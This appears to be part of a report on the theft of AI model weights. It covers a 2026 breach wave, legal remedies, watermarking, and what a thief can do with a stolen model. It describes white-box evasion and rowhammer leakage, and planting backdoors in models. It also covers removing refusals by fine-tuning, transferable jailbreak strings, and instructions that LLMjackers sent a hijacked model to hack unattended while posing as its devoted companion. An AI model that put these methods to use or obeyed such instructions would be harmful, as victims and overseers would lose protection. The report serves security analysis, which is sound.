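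Press accounts differ on which intrusion reached the models. Claims Journal attributes the loss of "incomplete models" to the first. David and Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (2026) also list the models with the findings about the first intrusion, before turning to the second. But Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, mentions datasets and "other AI-related data" only after describing the second. A Chinese report by 杨 (2026), *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, gives a single list for both. The first intrusion is the more likely route, but the second may have exposed models too, since development machines are a natural place to keep unfinished ones.

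It is also unclear what "incomplete" means. 杨 describes the weights as unfinished, which suggests copies saved partway through training. A copy saved late in training often works nearly as well as the final model. If the intruder instead got only some of a model's files, whole layers could be missing. But if the customer had started from a published model, the intruder could fill the gaps with the published weights and might get a usable model.

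Fireworks has not publicly named the owners of these models. The three customers whose statements David covers described other losses:

- Uber said the intruder used Fireworks's valid credentials to read driver's licence data in a cloud environment that Uber had built for the company. Uber's alerts did not go off. This happened on October 7, a day after Fireworks had discovered the misuse and begun to contain it.
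- Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had given Fireworks a key to a storage bucket. The bucket held records of what its coding agents had done, and some of these contained working credentials. An attacker used them to tamper with an extension that Cursor then distributed for about 11 hours.
- Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, lost transcripts of conversations with its AI assistant.

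These companies all point to Fireworks, but David notes that no public statement confirms a single intrusion behind all three incidents.

Customers learned the extent of the damage in stages. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) reports that Fireworks told Notion on November 2 that intruders had accessed a small dataset, which turned out to contain only artificial test data. Notion disconnected its systems by the next morning and deleted everything it had stored at Fireworks on November 4. Two days later, Fireworks warned that real customer data might be involved, and on November 8 it confirmed the final dataset. The count of Uber's affected users also grew. The first notices that Bot Mutiny reported, in three states, listed about 7,870 people, but a few days later *Hackers Take Uber Data For A Ride, Stealing Nearly 150,000 Driver Licenses* (Lilly, 2026) put the number at over 149,000.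 The owner of a stolen model could also learn the extent of the theft gradually, and deleting the original from the host would not remove copies already taken.

杨 reports that Fireworks replaced the affected credentials, removed unnecessary permissions and tightened its network and storage rules. It also moved some training jobs to an isolated environment and temporarily stopped customers from uploading and downloading certain datasets themselves. It found no impact on its main service for running models or on its Training SDK, a toolkit for customers who train models.

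### A wave aimed mostly at access

Fireworks was one of at least nine platforms for AI developers that disclosed incidents in October 2026. *"Black October" for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026) lists the others as Andromeda, Zeabur, Lightning AI, OpenCode, Railway, Warp, CommandCode and Northflank. By November 3, Read and McCarthy, who work at Wiz, had added three more, including NVIDIA's Brev. Zeabur announced that it would shut down because of its incident.

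The attackers got in by different routes. Fireworks, Zeabur and Lightning AI traced their incidents to credentials, Railway suspected a flaw in its build systems, and Warp suggested an outside supplier. In all the public reports, though, the attackers searched for stored environment variables, especially keys to AI services. Fireworks, OpenCode and Warp also saw signs that the attackers were using groups of AI agents.

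Read and McCarthy followed two keys that attackers had taken from one of the platforms. Within 30 minutes of the reported theft, someone tested each key with a single request, which failed with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and then succeeded with Claude Opus 5.5. For the next few days, a program made between 14 and 120 requests a day with each key, apparently to check that it still worked. On the fourth day, someone tried one of the keys on models from many companies. The main use began a few hours later, with about 800,000 requests in 30 hours, or more than seven a second, before the key stopped working. About 90% of these requests succeeded.

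This practice is called LLMjacking, and Fireworks attributes its own breaches to a financially motivated group that engages in it. Bot Mutiny could not verify the attribution. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes the business. Greig reports that Google's security researchers had seen fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a day, and up to $1 million in total at some organisations.

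To such a group, a key to a leading model is usually worth more than a customer's half-trained model. The key gives immediate access to a better model and is easy to resell, whereas a stolen weight file can be sold only to someone who wants that particular model. The Fireworks intruders may therefore have copied the incomplete models because they were stored near the secrets. OpenCode and CommandCode gave a different motive, saying their attackers wanted access to models to distil them.

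OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not publicly confirmed any theft of the weights of their proprietary models. In early 2023, an intruder took details of OpenAI's technology from an internal discussion forum. OpenAI told its staff that April but did not tell the public. The New York Times revealed the breach in July 2024 and reported that the intruder had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models.

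### Takedown requests and copyright

An owner who finds a stolen model on a website can ask the site to remove it. Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a website is generally not liable for infringing files its users upload if it removes them promptly after a valid notice. The owner has to identify the work and the location of the uploaded copy, and state a good-faith belief that the upload is unauthorised. The uploader can object, and the site then normally restores the file after 10 to 14 business days unless the owner sues.

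Takedown requests work best in the first hours, while few copies exist. A torrent has no central site to notify, and people could still download LLaMA from one another after Meta's requests. A site can remove a file to avoid legal trouble without deciding whether the complaint is correct, so a successful takedown does not prove that copyright protects weights.

There is good reason to doubt that American copyright protects a model's weights, because it requires a human author and at least a little creativity. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the Supreme Court ruled that the effort of compiling a telephone directory was not enough, which would weaken the owner's most obvious argument, the cost of training. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court confirmed that a machine cannot be the author. An AI company's engineers choose the architecture, data and training settings, but an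 algorithm calculates the value of each weight.

Owners can reply that copyright law protects computer programs, which it defines as instructions used "directly or indirectly in a computer". They can also point out that copyright protects compiled code, even though a machine produces it from what a programmer wrote. The comparison is weak, because compiled code carries out the programmer's steps, while nobody wrote the steps a trained network follows. One could also argue that weights are only data for a program to process. American courts have not settled whether copyright protects weights.

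European law has a separate right for databases, but it protects investment in collecting existing data. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2004 that the cost of creating data does not count. Training creates a model's weights, so the right probably does not cover them. An owner is in a stronger position if the thief also took source code, as happened to NovelAI, because copyright clearly covers code that people wrote.

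A Chinese case suggests that owners could also sue for unfair competition, without having to establish copyright in the weights. Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, had a model that turned people in videos into comic-book characters. It sued the company behind B612, a rival camera app, over a similar effect. In 2025, the Beijing Intellectual Property Court found that the rival had used the structure and parameters of Douyin's model. The court held that this was unfair competition and upheld an award of about 1.6 million yuan, roughly $220,000.

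### Trade secrets and reasonable measures

Trade-secret law fits model weights better than copyright does, because it does not require an author. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information qualifies if its owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret and it is valuable because others don't know it. A court can order a thief to stop using the information and to pay damages covering the owner's losses and the thief's gains. If the theft was wilful and malicious, the court can add up to twice those damages.

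A company's access control can therefore decide its case. In *Yellowfin Yachts v. Barker Boatworks* (2018), a boat builder lost its claim over customer data that a former employee had kept. The employee had refused to sign a confidentiality agreement, and the company had encouraged him to store the data on his own phone and laptop. An AI company that left its model in a storage bucket open to every user of a cloud service would have a similar problem. The law requires reasonable protection, so a company can still win after a break-in if it can show permissions limited to named users, access logs, encryption and confidentiality agreements. The logs may also identify the thief.

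Trade secret law does not count reverse engineering as an improper way to learn a secret. Someone who extracts a model from an app on their own phone can use this as a defence, although the app's terms may forbid reverse engineering. Breaking the model's encryption could be illegal under a separate rule that protects copyrighted works, but only if copyright covers the model's weights.

A trade-secret claim also gets weaker as the file spreads. In 2004, a California appeals court overturned an order against people who had posted DeCSS, a program for decrypting DVDs, because it had already spread so widely online that the information was probably no longer secret. The same reasoning would help someone who downloads a model a year after it leaks. The person who leaked it would still be liable, as might anyone who knowingly used a stolen copy while it was still secret.

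An owner who can't identify the thief may instead sue the company that was storing the model. On November 17, 2026, a former Uber driver filed a proposed class action against Fireworks, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Sued Over Uber Driver Data Breach* (2026). The complaint concerns images of driver's licences and alleges that Fireworks lacked safeguards suited to such sensitive data. The owner of a stolen model could make a similar allegation. That owner would also have a contract with the hosting company, and the contract might require security but limit the damages.

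### The Linwei Ding case

The nearest criminal precedent is the case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer indicted in 2024. Ding took documents about the computers on which Google trains and runs its models, rather than model weights. The subjects of these documents, which count as methods in Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' terms, included the designs of Google's AI chips, the software that lets thousands of chips work together, and a network card for fast communication between them.

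Prosecutors counted more than a thousand files, uploaded between May 2022 and May 2023. Ding copied text from Google's documents into the Notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account, which avoided immediate detection by Google's monitoring. Meanwhile, he was working with one Chinese technology company and founding another. He also had a colleague scan his badge at a Google building in the US while he was in China. Google found the uploads only after learning in December 2023 that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as his company's chief executive.

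Ding's lawyers argued that the documents could not be trade secrets because thousands of Google employees had access to them. In January 2026 the jury nevertheless convicted him on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which is stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government. A company can evidently give many employees access without losing trade-secret protection, at least if it has other safeguards, such as Google's guards, network monitoring and confidentiality agreements.

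Laws against hacking would be less useful against such an insider. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that a police officer had not broken the main federal computer-crime law by looking up a licence plate for money, because he was allowed to use the database. An engineer with permission to read a model could make the same argument.

### Recognising a stolen copy

A lawsuit over a stolen model requires evidence that the defendant's model is a copy. If the thief has not changed the files, the owner can compare hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents. Two different files practically never have the same hash. But changing a single weight changes the hash, so the owner needs other tests if someone has rounded the copy's weights or retrained it.

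One option is to put a watermark in the weights before deployment. In the method that Uchida and colleagues published in 2017, the owner chooses a secret message, such as 64 bits, and a secret table of random numbers, X. Each bit comes from a weighted sum of some of the model's weights:

bit j = 1 if Σ Xⱼᵢ × wᵢ is positive, otherwise 0

Here wᵢ is the i-th weight. During training, a small penalty pushes each sum towards the correct sign, with little effect on the model's accuracy. To check a suspect model, the owner applies the same table to that model's weights and reads the bits. An unrelated model would get each bit right about half the time, so the chance that all 64 match is 1 in 2⁶⁴, or about 1 in 18 billion billion. If retraining has damaged the message, a match of at least 56 bits is still strong evidence, because an unrelated model would reach it about once in 3.6 billion tries.

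These odds hold only if the owner chose the message and table beforehand. Anyone can look at a finished model and invent a table that produces their own name. The owner should therefore deposit a hash of the secret with a neutral party before releasing the model, and reveal the secret only in a dispute. A thief can also add a second watermark, perhaps with a program like the one *THEMIS* describes for phone apps. The deposit would show whose watermark came first.

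This check requires the suspect's weights, which a thief running the model on a private server will not provide voluntarily, though a court may be able to order access. The owner can instead use a watermark that is detectable in the model's answers. Adi and colleagues (2018) trained image classifiers to give chosen wrong labels to 100 abstract pictures. With ten possible labels, an unrelated model would give about 10 of the chosen answers by chance, while a copy would give nearly all of them. The owner can run this test through ordinary queries, but a thief who suspects it can block odd-looking pictures or retrain the model.

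Watermarks are not yet reliable against a determined thief. Lukas and colleagues (2022) tried a large set of removal methods on published watermarks for image classifiers and concluded that none was robust in practice. Liu and colleagues (2024) showed that false accusations are also possible, because a dishonest accuser can prepare test inputs that make an independently developed model look stolen. A watermark is most useful against someone who doesn't know it is there, such as a customer's employee who uploads the file unchanged. If the watermark contains a different message for each customer, it can also identify whose copy was leaked. Mensch did not say whether Mistral's watermark had served this purpose.

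A fingerprint uses features the model already has, so an owner can check for one even without having prepared anything. The simplest compares the two sets of weights, a and b, by their cosine similarity:

similarity = Σ aᵢbᵢ ÷ (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

An exact copy scores 1, and a rounded or lightly retrained copy scores close to 1. Two models trained separately from random starting points usually score near 0. For a million weights, chance would typically produce a score about 0.001 above or below 0, so even 0.1 would be hard to explain as a coincidence. A thief can defeat this test by rearranging the model's internal units along with all their connections, which changes the order of the weights but not the model's answers. Researchers have designed fingerprints that don't depend on this order.

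Copying is harder to prove when both models were trained from the same public model. The leaked Mistral model started from Llama 2, so it would resemble any other model built on Llama 2, even one that copied nothing from Mistral. The owner can subtract the published Llama 2 weights from both its own model and the suspected copy, then compare only the differences. If those match, the evidence of copying is much stronger, because two companies that train the same public model separately will not normally make the same changes.

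A weaker test can easily mislead, as a public dispute in July 2025 shows. An anonymous group called HonestAGI compared a statistic from each layer of Huawei's Pangu Pro model with the same statistic from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, whose weights are public. It found a correlation of 0.927 and concluded that Huawei had built its model from Alibaba's. Huawei denied this, and critics objected that unrelated models could also score highly on this test. A few dozen summary numbers are much more likely to match by coincidence than millions of individual weights.

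## What can an attacker do with a stolen model?

A thief can run the stolen model without paying for access. Having the weights also helps with attacks that are difficult or impossible for someone who can only use the model through a website, including attacks on the original model while it is still in service.

### Calculating an input that fools the model

An evasion attack changes an input slightly so that a model misjudges it. Someone might alter a picture of a weapon so that a website's filter accepts it, or alter a malicious program so that a virus scanner misses it. The attack is called white-box if the attacker uses knowledge of the model's weights and architecture.

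During training, a program measures how wrong the model's answer is with a number called the loss, L. It then calculates the gradient, which gives the effect on L of a small increase in each weight, and adjusts the weights to reduce L. An attacker with the weights can do the same calculation for the input instead. For a picture, this gradient, written ∇L, has one number for each pixel value. The simplest attack, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy published in 2014, moves every pixel value by the same small amount in the direction that increases the loss:

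x' = x + ε·sign(∇L)

Here x is the original picture, x' is the altered one, ε is the size of the change, and sign(∇L) is +1 or −1 for each pixel value.

Take a linear classifier that looks at four pixels and reports a weapon if its score is above zero:

score = 2x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃ − 2x₄

A picture of a weapon has the values (0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.6), which give a score of 0.3, so the classifier is right. The loss increases as the score falls, so the signs of the gradient are the opposite of the signs of the weights: (−1, +1, −1, +1). With ε = 0.05, the altered picture is (0.45, 0.45, 0.25, 0.65), and its score is

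0.90 − 0.45 + 0.75 − 1.30 = −0.10

The classifier no longer reports a weapon.

The score fell by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. With more pixels this sum is larger, so a smaller ε is enough. A 224 × 224 colour picture has 150,528 values. If every weight were 0.01 or −0.01, changing each value by 0.001, too little for anyone to see, would move the score by about 1.5. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only 0.004.

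Neural networks are nonlinear, so the gradient is accurate only close to the current input. Attackers often take several small steps and recalculate the gradient after each. *Smart App Attack* (Huang and Chen, 2022) notes that white-box attacks often have near-perfect success rates.

### Practising on a private copy

Without the weights, an attacker has to estimate the gradient by sending queries. Testing each pixel value separately would take more than 150,000 queries for a single step on one picture. Better methods need far fewer, but the owner can still log the queries, charge for them or block the account. With a private copy, the attacker can experiment without limit and send only the finished picture to the owner's model, where it looks like any other query.

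RAND describes models stolen through distillation as safe "training ranges" for finding weaknesses before attacking the original. An exact copy is better for this purpose because an input that fools it will also fool the original, as long as the owner still runs the same version and prepares inputs in the same way.

The input may still work if the owner has since retrained the model. Models trained on similar data tend to rely on similar features, so a change that hides a feature from one model often hides it from another. This effect, called transfer, is especially useful when both models started from the same public one. Huang, Hu and Chen (2021), in *Robustness of on-device Models*, successfully attacked ten out of ten real Android apps by finding public models similar to the ones inside them.

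Transfer also affects language models. In 2023, Zou and colleagues used the weights of open models to calculate strings of text that made those models answer forbidden questions. Many of the strings also worked on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose weights the researchers did not have, but few worked on Claude 2. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that attackers may use open models to find flaws in similar closed ones, because providers can monitor anyone who searches the closed models directly. A stolen copy of the closed model would be more useful for this than a similar open model.

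### An incomplete copy can be enough

In *DeepSteal* (2021), Rakin, Chowdhuryy and colleagues tested how much of a model an attacker needs. Their attacker can run an ordinary program on the same machine as the victim's model and knows the model's architecture, but never sees its outputs. The attacker also has a small part of the training data, less than 8% in the main experiments.

The attack uses rowhammer, a fault in memory chips. These chips store bits as electric charge in rows of cells, and reading the neighbouring rows many times in quick succession can flip a vulnerable cell. The flip normally happens only if the cells directly above and below hold the opposite value. The researchers used their own data to set the vulnerable cell to 0 and the cell below it to 1, and got the operating system to place the victim's weights in the row above. If the cell flipped, the victim's bit was 1,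 and if not, it was 0. This let them read the victim's memory without changing it.

After about 4,000 rounds, the attack had recovered the top bit of about 90% of the weights in the image classifier ResNet-18, and 55% to 63% of the weights in full. About 96% of the leaked bits were correct.

Rakin and colleagues then trained a substitute model. Each weight in the victim was an 8-bit whole number, which has 256 possible values, from −128 to 127. A top bit of 0 limits the weight to between 0 and 127, and if the next bit is 1, the range is 64 to 127. The training kept each weight within its known range and pulled it towards the middle:

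training loss = error on the images + λ × distance of the weights from the middle of their ranges

The number λ sets the strength of the pull. Weights recovered in full stayed fixed.

The researchers used the substitute model to compute altered images, then gave them to the victim model. The table shows results for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten categories, when the attacker used only the top bits.

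| Victim | Time spent leaking bits | Substitute's accuracy | Victim's normal accuracy | Victim's accuracy under attack: architecture only | Top bits leaked | All weights known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 10.4 days | 89.59% | 93.16% | 61.33% | 1.61% | 0% |
| ResNet-34 | 17.4 days | 90.16% | 93.11% | 62.69% | 1.03% | 0% |
| VGG-11 | 8.9 days | 81.56% | 89.96% | 61.19% | 18.55% | 4.63% |

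For the two ResNet models, the partial copy was almost as useful to the attacker as the whole model. The top bit gives little more than a weight's sign, so an attacker doesn't need precise weights to fool this kind of classifier. Stopping early made the attack less effective, but after 7.8 days of leaking, it still cut ResNet-18's accuracy to 8.13%.

An owner can make evasion harder with adversarial training, in which the model learns from altered images as well as normal ones. This training lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy on normal images to 83.62%. The substitute's images cut accuracy only to 76.78%, while an attacker with all the weights cut it to 43.12%.

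The tests used small image classifiers on an older processor with DDR3 memory. Rakin and colleagues expect similar results with the newer DDR4, but they did not test DDR4, language models, or models running on GPUs.

### Attacks on real apps

Huang and Chen tried evasion attacks on models they had extracted from apps. They collected 63,112 Android apps from Google Play and found 394 that contained models in TensorFlow Lite, a format for phones. In 53 of these apps, the developers had started from a public model and trained it further.

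TensorFlow Lite models are meant for running, not training, so they do not readily provide gradients. To get around this, the researchers compared each app's model layer by layer with public models to find which one the developer had used and how much of it had changed. They then trained a stand-in from the same public model and used it to calculate altered images. The attack worked on 38 of the 53 apps (72%). The failures were partly due to missing category lists and a lack of suitable pictures.

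They describe three of the apps in detail, with 50 test images for each:

- An app for detecting skin cancer misclassified 94% of altered melanoma pictures. In one example it told the user that the skin was healthy.
- An app that warns drivers about traffic signs misread 76% of altered stop signs.
- An app that identifies banknotes for visually impaired people got 56% of altered 500-rupee notes wrong. It read one as 2,000 rupees.

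In separate laboratory tests, the researchers measured how much the extracted model helped an attacker. Images calculated on the public model alone fooled a traffic-sign classifier 34% of the time. Using details of the target model raised this to 78%. For a flower classifier, the rate rose from 14% to 44%.

These results show that the models are easy to fool, but harming a user is harder. The skin-cancer app analyses a photo the user takes, so an attacker would have to change the photo on the user's phone. An attacker can put a sticker on a road sign, but the sticker has to keep fooling the model as the distance, angle and light change.

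### Recovering training data

A stolen model can also reveal some of the data used to train it. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and usually assigns high probabilities to passages it has memorised. Many online services hide these probabilities, but anyone with the weights can calculate them for any text.

High probability alone is weak evidence, because any model finds a common phrase likely. If the owner started from a public model, the thief can compare the two:

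ratio = probability in the stolen model ÷ probability in the public model

Suppose a passage has 20 tokens, and the stolen model gives each one a probability of 0.6 while the public model gives it 0.1. The stolen model's probability for the whole passage is then 6²⁰, or about 3.7 quadrillion, times the public model's, so the passage or something very similar was almost certainly in the owner's private data. The thief can have the stolen model generate large amounts of text and compare the two models' probabilities to pick out the passages most likely to come from that data.

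In 2021, Carlini and colleagues ran this kind of search on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. They checked 1,800 promising passages and confirmed that 604 came from the training data. Some of those contained people's names, phone numbers and addresses.

Most training data is probably safe from this method, because a model's weights are much smaller than the text it learned from. Carlini and colleagues later estimated that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, had memorised at least 1% of its training data. Models memorised more if they were larger or had seen the same text many times. Even a small percentage can be serious if the data includes medical records or passwords.

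A model's weights can also reveal images from its training data. Haim and colleagues (2022) reconstructed recognisable training images from the weights of small classifiers, without any other information about the images. The classifiers were trained on only a few hundred images, and the method has not been shown to work on large commercial models.

### Altered copies and unlicensed services

A thief can alter a stolen model before releasing it for others to download, for example by adding a backdoor. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until it receives a trigger, such as a symbol in a picture or an unusual phrase. DeepPayload (Li et al., 2021) showed that an attacker can add a backdoor to a finished phone model without retraining it, by attaching a small network that detects the trigger. The backdoor worked 93.5% of the time and reduced normal accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points.

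Users of a public model can compare its hash with the one its developer publishes, but users of a leaked secret model usually can't, because the owner has not published a hash. They can test its answers, but ordinary tests are unlikely to include a backdoor's trigger. A backdoor is therefore a plausible risk, although none of the leaks described in the previous section led to a confirmed case.

A thief can also sell access to the model. RAND lists imitation products among the uses of copied models, and an exact copy would compete directly with the original. But the owner can query a public service and look for a watermark or other signs of copying. A company that uses a stolen model only internally is much harder to catch. Public sellers may also struggle to find buyers, since customers who need contracts and reliable support are unlikely to buy from an anonymous seller.

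### Removing a language model's safeguards

Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, such as requests for help making a weapon. This training changes the models' behaviour but leaves most of their knowledge in place. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) notes that anyone with a model's weights can remove the refusals with a small amount of further training, or even a single edit. No one has published experiments on stolen closed models, so the nearest evidence comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights.

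*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b before releasing it. The researchers trained a version to comply with unsafe requests, which reduced its refusal rate to nearly 0% and preserved its general abilities. They then trained it further in biology, using expert data and a web browser. On one biology test, the altered version scored higher than human experts, while the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. The altered version still did worse than the experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

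Wallace and colleagues found that the altered model did worse than OpenAI's o3 on all but one of their own biology tests. On a set of outside tests, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1, another open-weight model. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little to the existing danger. That conclusion depended on the model's modest abilities and the availability of similar models, and neither condition would hold if someone stole a leading closed model.

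Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when nobody intends it. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports tests on seven chat models trained on harmless data. Training adapters on Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions and answers, weakened refusals in all 21 attempts. The share of harmful requests that a model answered rose by a median of 22 percentage points. Dolly, another general set, had the same median effect, and a set of programming instructions raised the share by 15 points. Training all of a model's weights had a larger effect, and those models answered 41% to 84% of harmful requests. Data for narrow tasks mostly made little difference.

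*TamperBench* (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, including some with defences built into their weights, against nine kinds of tampering, and found that current defences largely failed. Another approach is to delete the dangerous knowledge so that an attacker gains little by removing the model's refusals. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* tested this with harmless facts and skills in place of dangerous ones. No method it tested met all three requirements for success: working on a finished model, withstanding attempts to restore the deleted ability, and leaving other abilities intact.

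The developer of a stolen closed model may have done less than the developers of these open models to prepare it for use by strangers. OpenAI, for example, reduced the amount of biology in gpt-oss's training data, although it found no clear effect on the model's abilities. A closed model may also be far more capable, which makes losing its safeguards more serious. But a thief may lack the instructions and software that come with open models. Wallace and colleagues also used OpenAI's own training system and assumed an attacker with a budget in the millions of dollars. Removing refusals alone takes much less, but further training on a very large model still requires many GPUs.

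### Safeguards outside the weights

Many safeguards are separate programs that check requests and answers, so a thief who copies only the weights gets the model without those safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products built on the same model. Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2.

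When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer requests on some sensitive topics. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This fallback works only while requests go through Anthropic's servers. Someone who stole Fable's underlying model would probably have something closer to Mythos, with any refusals Anthropic had trained into the weights but without the fallback. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that providers often label or watermark AI-generated content as they serve it, and that these marks disappear when someone runs a model privately.

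Recent tests give an idea of what a leading model can do without such checks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which followed many good security practices and had no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards turned off, broke into the network in every completed run without human help. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

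In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, and the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429. The models faced no active defenders, and a setup error gave them more initial access than AISI had intended, so a real company could be harder to attack. AISI also stresses that the results do not apply to the public versions, which have their safeguards on, but a thief with the weights could run the model without those safeguards. The median cost of $168 is within the budget of a hobbyist in RAND's lowest class of attacker, though the hobbyist would still need the hardware to run the model.

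### What limits a thief

The largest models need a lot of hardware to run. Companies rarely publish the sizes of their closed models, but *Fool's Gold* (2026) lists two recent open-weight models that give a sense of scale. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. At 1 byte per parameter, GLM-5.2 would need at least 10 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each and Kimi K3 at least 35, before counting the memory needed to process requests. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* therefore expects misuse of the largest open models to be concentrated among well-resourced groups. The same should be true of stolen models of that size.

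Running costs also reduce the value of a theft. If a GPU rents for $3 an hour, 35 of them cost $75,600 for a 30-day month, whether or not anyone uses the model. Anthropic charges $40 per million output tokens for Fable 5.2, so the same money would buy nearly 1.9 billion output tokens, ignoring the charge for input. A thief who needs fewer tokens than that each month would spend less by paying Anthropic for them. Stealing the weights makes more sense for someone who plans to use the model heavily, or for purposes the owner would block.

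A thief who has only the weight files may not get good results. A company may have written its own serving software for its own type of chip, and a thief would have to rewrite it for ordinary GPUs. Many products also rely on search tools, private databases and programs that let the model work through a long task. Without these, the stolen model may do much worse than the product it came from. An experienced team could probably replace most of the missing parts, but that would take time.

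A stolen model loses value as better models are released. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared two OpenAI models on attacks against real software and hardware. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the easy challenges and 17% of the hard ones, while GPT-6 Astra solved 63% and 39%. A thief who had stolen GPT-5.6 Sol would not have gained that improvement. Free models also catch up. AISI found in 2025 that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed ones, and its later tests found a smaller gap. It cautions that open models may not match the more recent jumps in hacking ability so quickly, so a stolen model with a rare and dangerous skill could stay valuable for longer.

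### Attacks from hijacked models

Criminals can avoid most of these problems through LLMjacking, because someone else is already running the model. In *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, Markovic (2026) describes an attack tool that the security company Symantec discovered with a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. The attackers sent the decoy their complete instructions, apparently believing a real model would carry them out.

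The instructions were for the model to search the internet for new targets, break into websites, steal databases and credentials, and install software that mines cryptocurrency. It was to run for up to 100,000 steps without asking for human approval. The request also described about 74 tools the model could use, including some for controlling a network of infected machines. A day later, another request was for the model to decode a hidden command. The decoded command installed mining software and seemed to be aimed at camera servers.

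Investigators who trace such an attack may find the model's owner instead of the attacker. If the model's provider bans the account, the attacker can move to another victim. But the model can still refuse the attacker's requests. To get around refusals, the instructions described reading secret keys as normal programming work and gave the model the role of a companion devoted to the attacker. A thief with a private copy could remove the refusals instead.

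Symantec's decoy recorded more than 127,000 requests, most of which were searches for models, attempts to use stolen keys, or checks for exposed settings files. Because the decoy did not carry out the attackers' instructions, it showed what they wanted but not how often they had succeeded elsewhere.

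## How far does encryption protect a model?

An owner can encrypt a model while it crosses a network, while it sits on a disk and, on recent hardware, while it runs. Modern encryption is very hard to break directly, so thieves look for the key or for a place where the owner's machines decrypt the model.

### On the network

TLS gives two computers a shared secret key even though everyone along the route can read their first messages. It uses Diffie-Hellman key agreement. Suppose a server is downloading a model from a registry. Both know a prime number p and a base g, which need not be secret. The server picks a secret number a and sends g^a mod p, the remainder after dividing g^a by p. The registry picks b and sends g^b mod p. Each then raises the number it received to the power of its own secret:

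(g^b)^a mod p = (g^a)^b mod p

With p = 17, g = 3, a = 5 and b = 7, the server sends 5 and the registry sends 11. The server calculates 11^5 mod 17, the registry calculates 5^7 mod 17, and both get 10. An eavesdropper could find secrets this small by trial and error. Real connections use enormous numbers, or more often an equivalent calculation on elliptic curves, and no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer recover the secrets in a reasonable time.

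Key agreement alone doesn't show who is at the other end. An attacker who controls a router could agree on one key with the server and another with the registry, then decrypt and re-encrypt everything that passes between them. TLS therefore makes the registry present a certificate, in which a trusted organisation (a certificate authority) confirms that a public key belongs to a particular name. The registry also signs the opening messages with the matching private key, which an attacker who has copied the certificate doesn't have. The server checks the certificate's name, expiry date and authority, as well as the registry's signature.

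TLS 1.3, the current version, normally uses new secret numbers for each connection and then discards them. Someone who later steals the registry's private key can impersonate the registry, but can't decrypt traffic recorded earlier. TLS 1.2 also allows an older method in which the client encrypts the session's secret with the registry's long-term public key. Someone who steals the matching private key can decrypt every recorded session that used this method.

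In ordinary TLS, only the registry has a certificate, and the server identifies itself with a token or password. Mutual TLS requires certificates from both, so a thief who finds a token in published code also needs the private key of an approved machine. This adds little protection if the thief has broken into such a machine, because the key is usually stored on its disk.

Developers can undo much of this protection with one setting. Many companies issue their own certificates for internal machines, and a new server rejects these until it is configured to trust the company's certificate authority. The quickest fix is to make the server accept any certificate. The traffic is still encrypted, so a passive tap records nothing useful, but an attacker who can redirect traffic can present a homemade certificate, copy the model and pass it on. The download works normally, so nobody has a reason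 to investigate. Installing the company's authority certificate on the new server fixes the original error without this risk.

TLS also protects traffic only until it is decrypted. Many companies decrypt it at the edge of the data centre and forward it unencrypted inside. In October 2013, the Washington Post reported, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA and its British counterpart had tapped links between Google's data centres. User data sent to Google over encrypted connections crossed these links unencrypted, and Google later encrypted the links. In AI systems, the links between GPU servers are a likely place for the same weakness, because vLLM and PyTorch don't encrypt them by default.

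### On the disk

Cloud companies usually protect stored files with envelope encryption, which uses one key for the file and another to protect that key:

1. The program that stores the model generates a random 32-byte data key and encrypts the weight files with it.
2. It sends the data key to a key service. The service encrypts the data key with a master key, which never leaves the service's protected hardware, and sends back the result.
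3. The program saves the encrypted data key beside the encrypted files and erases the original data key.
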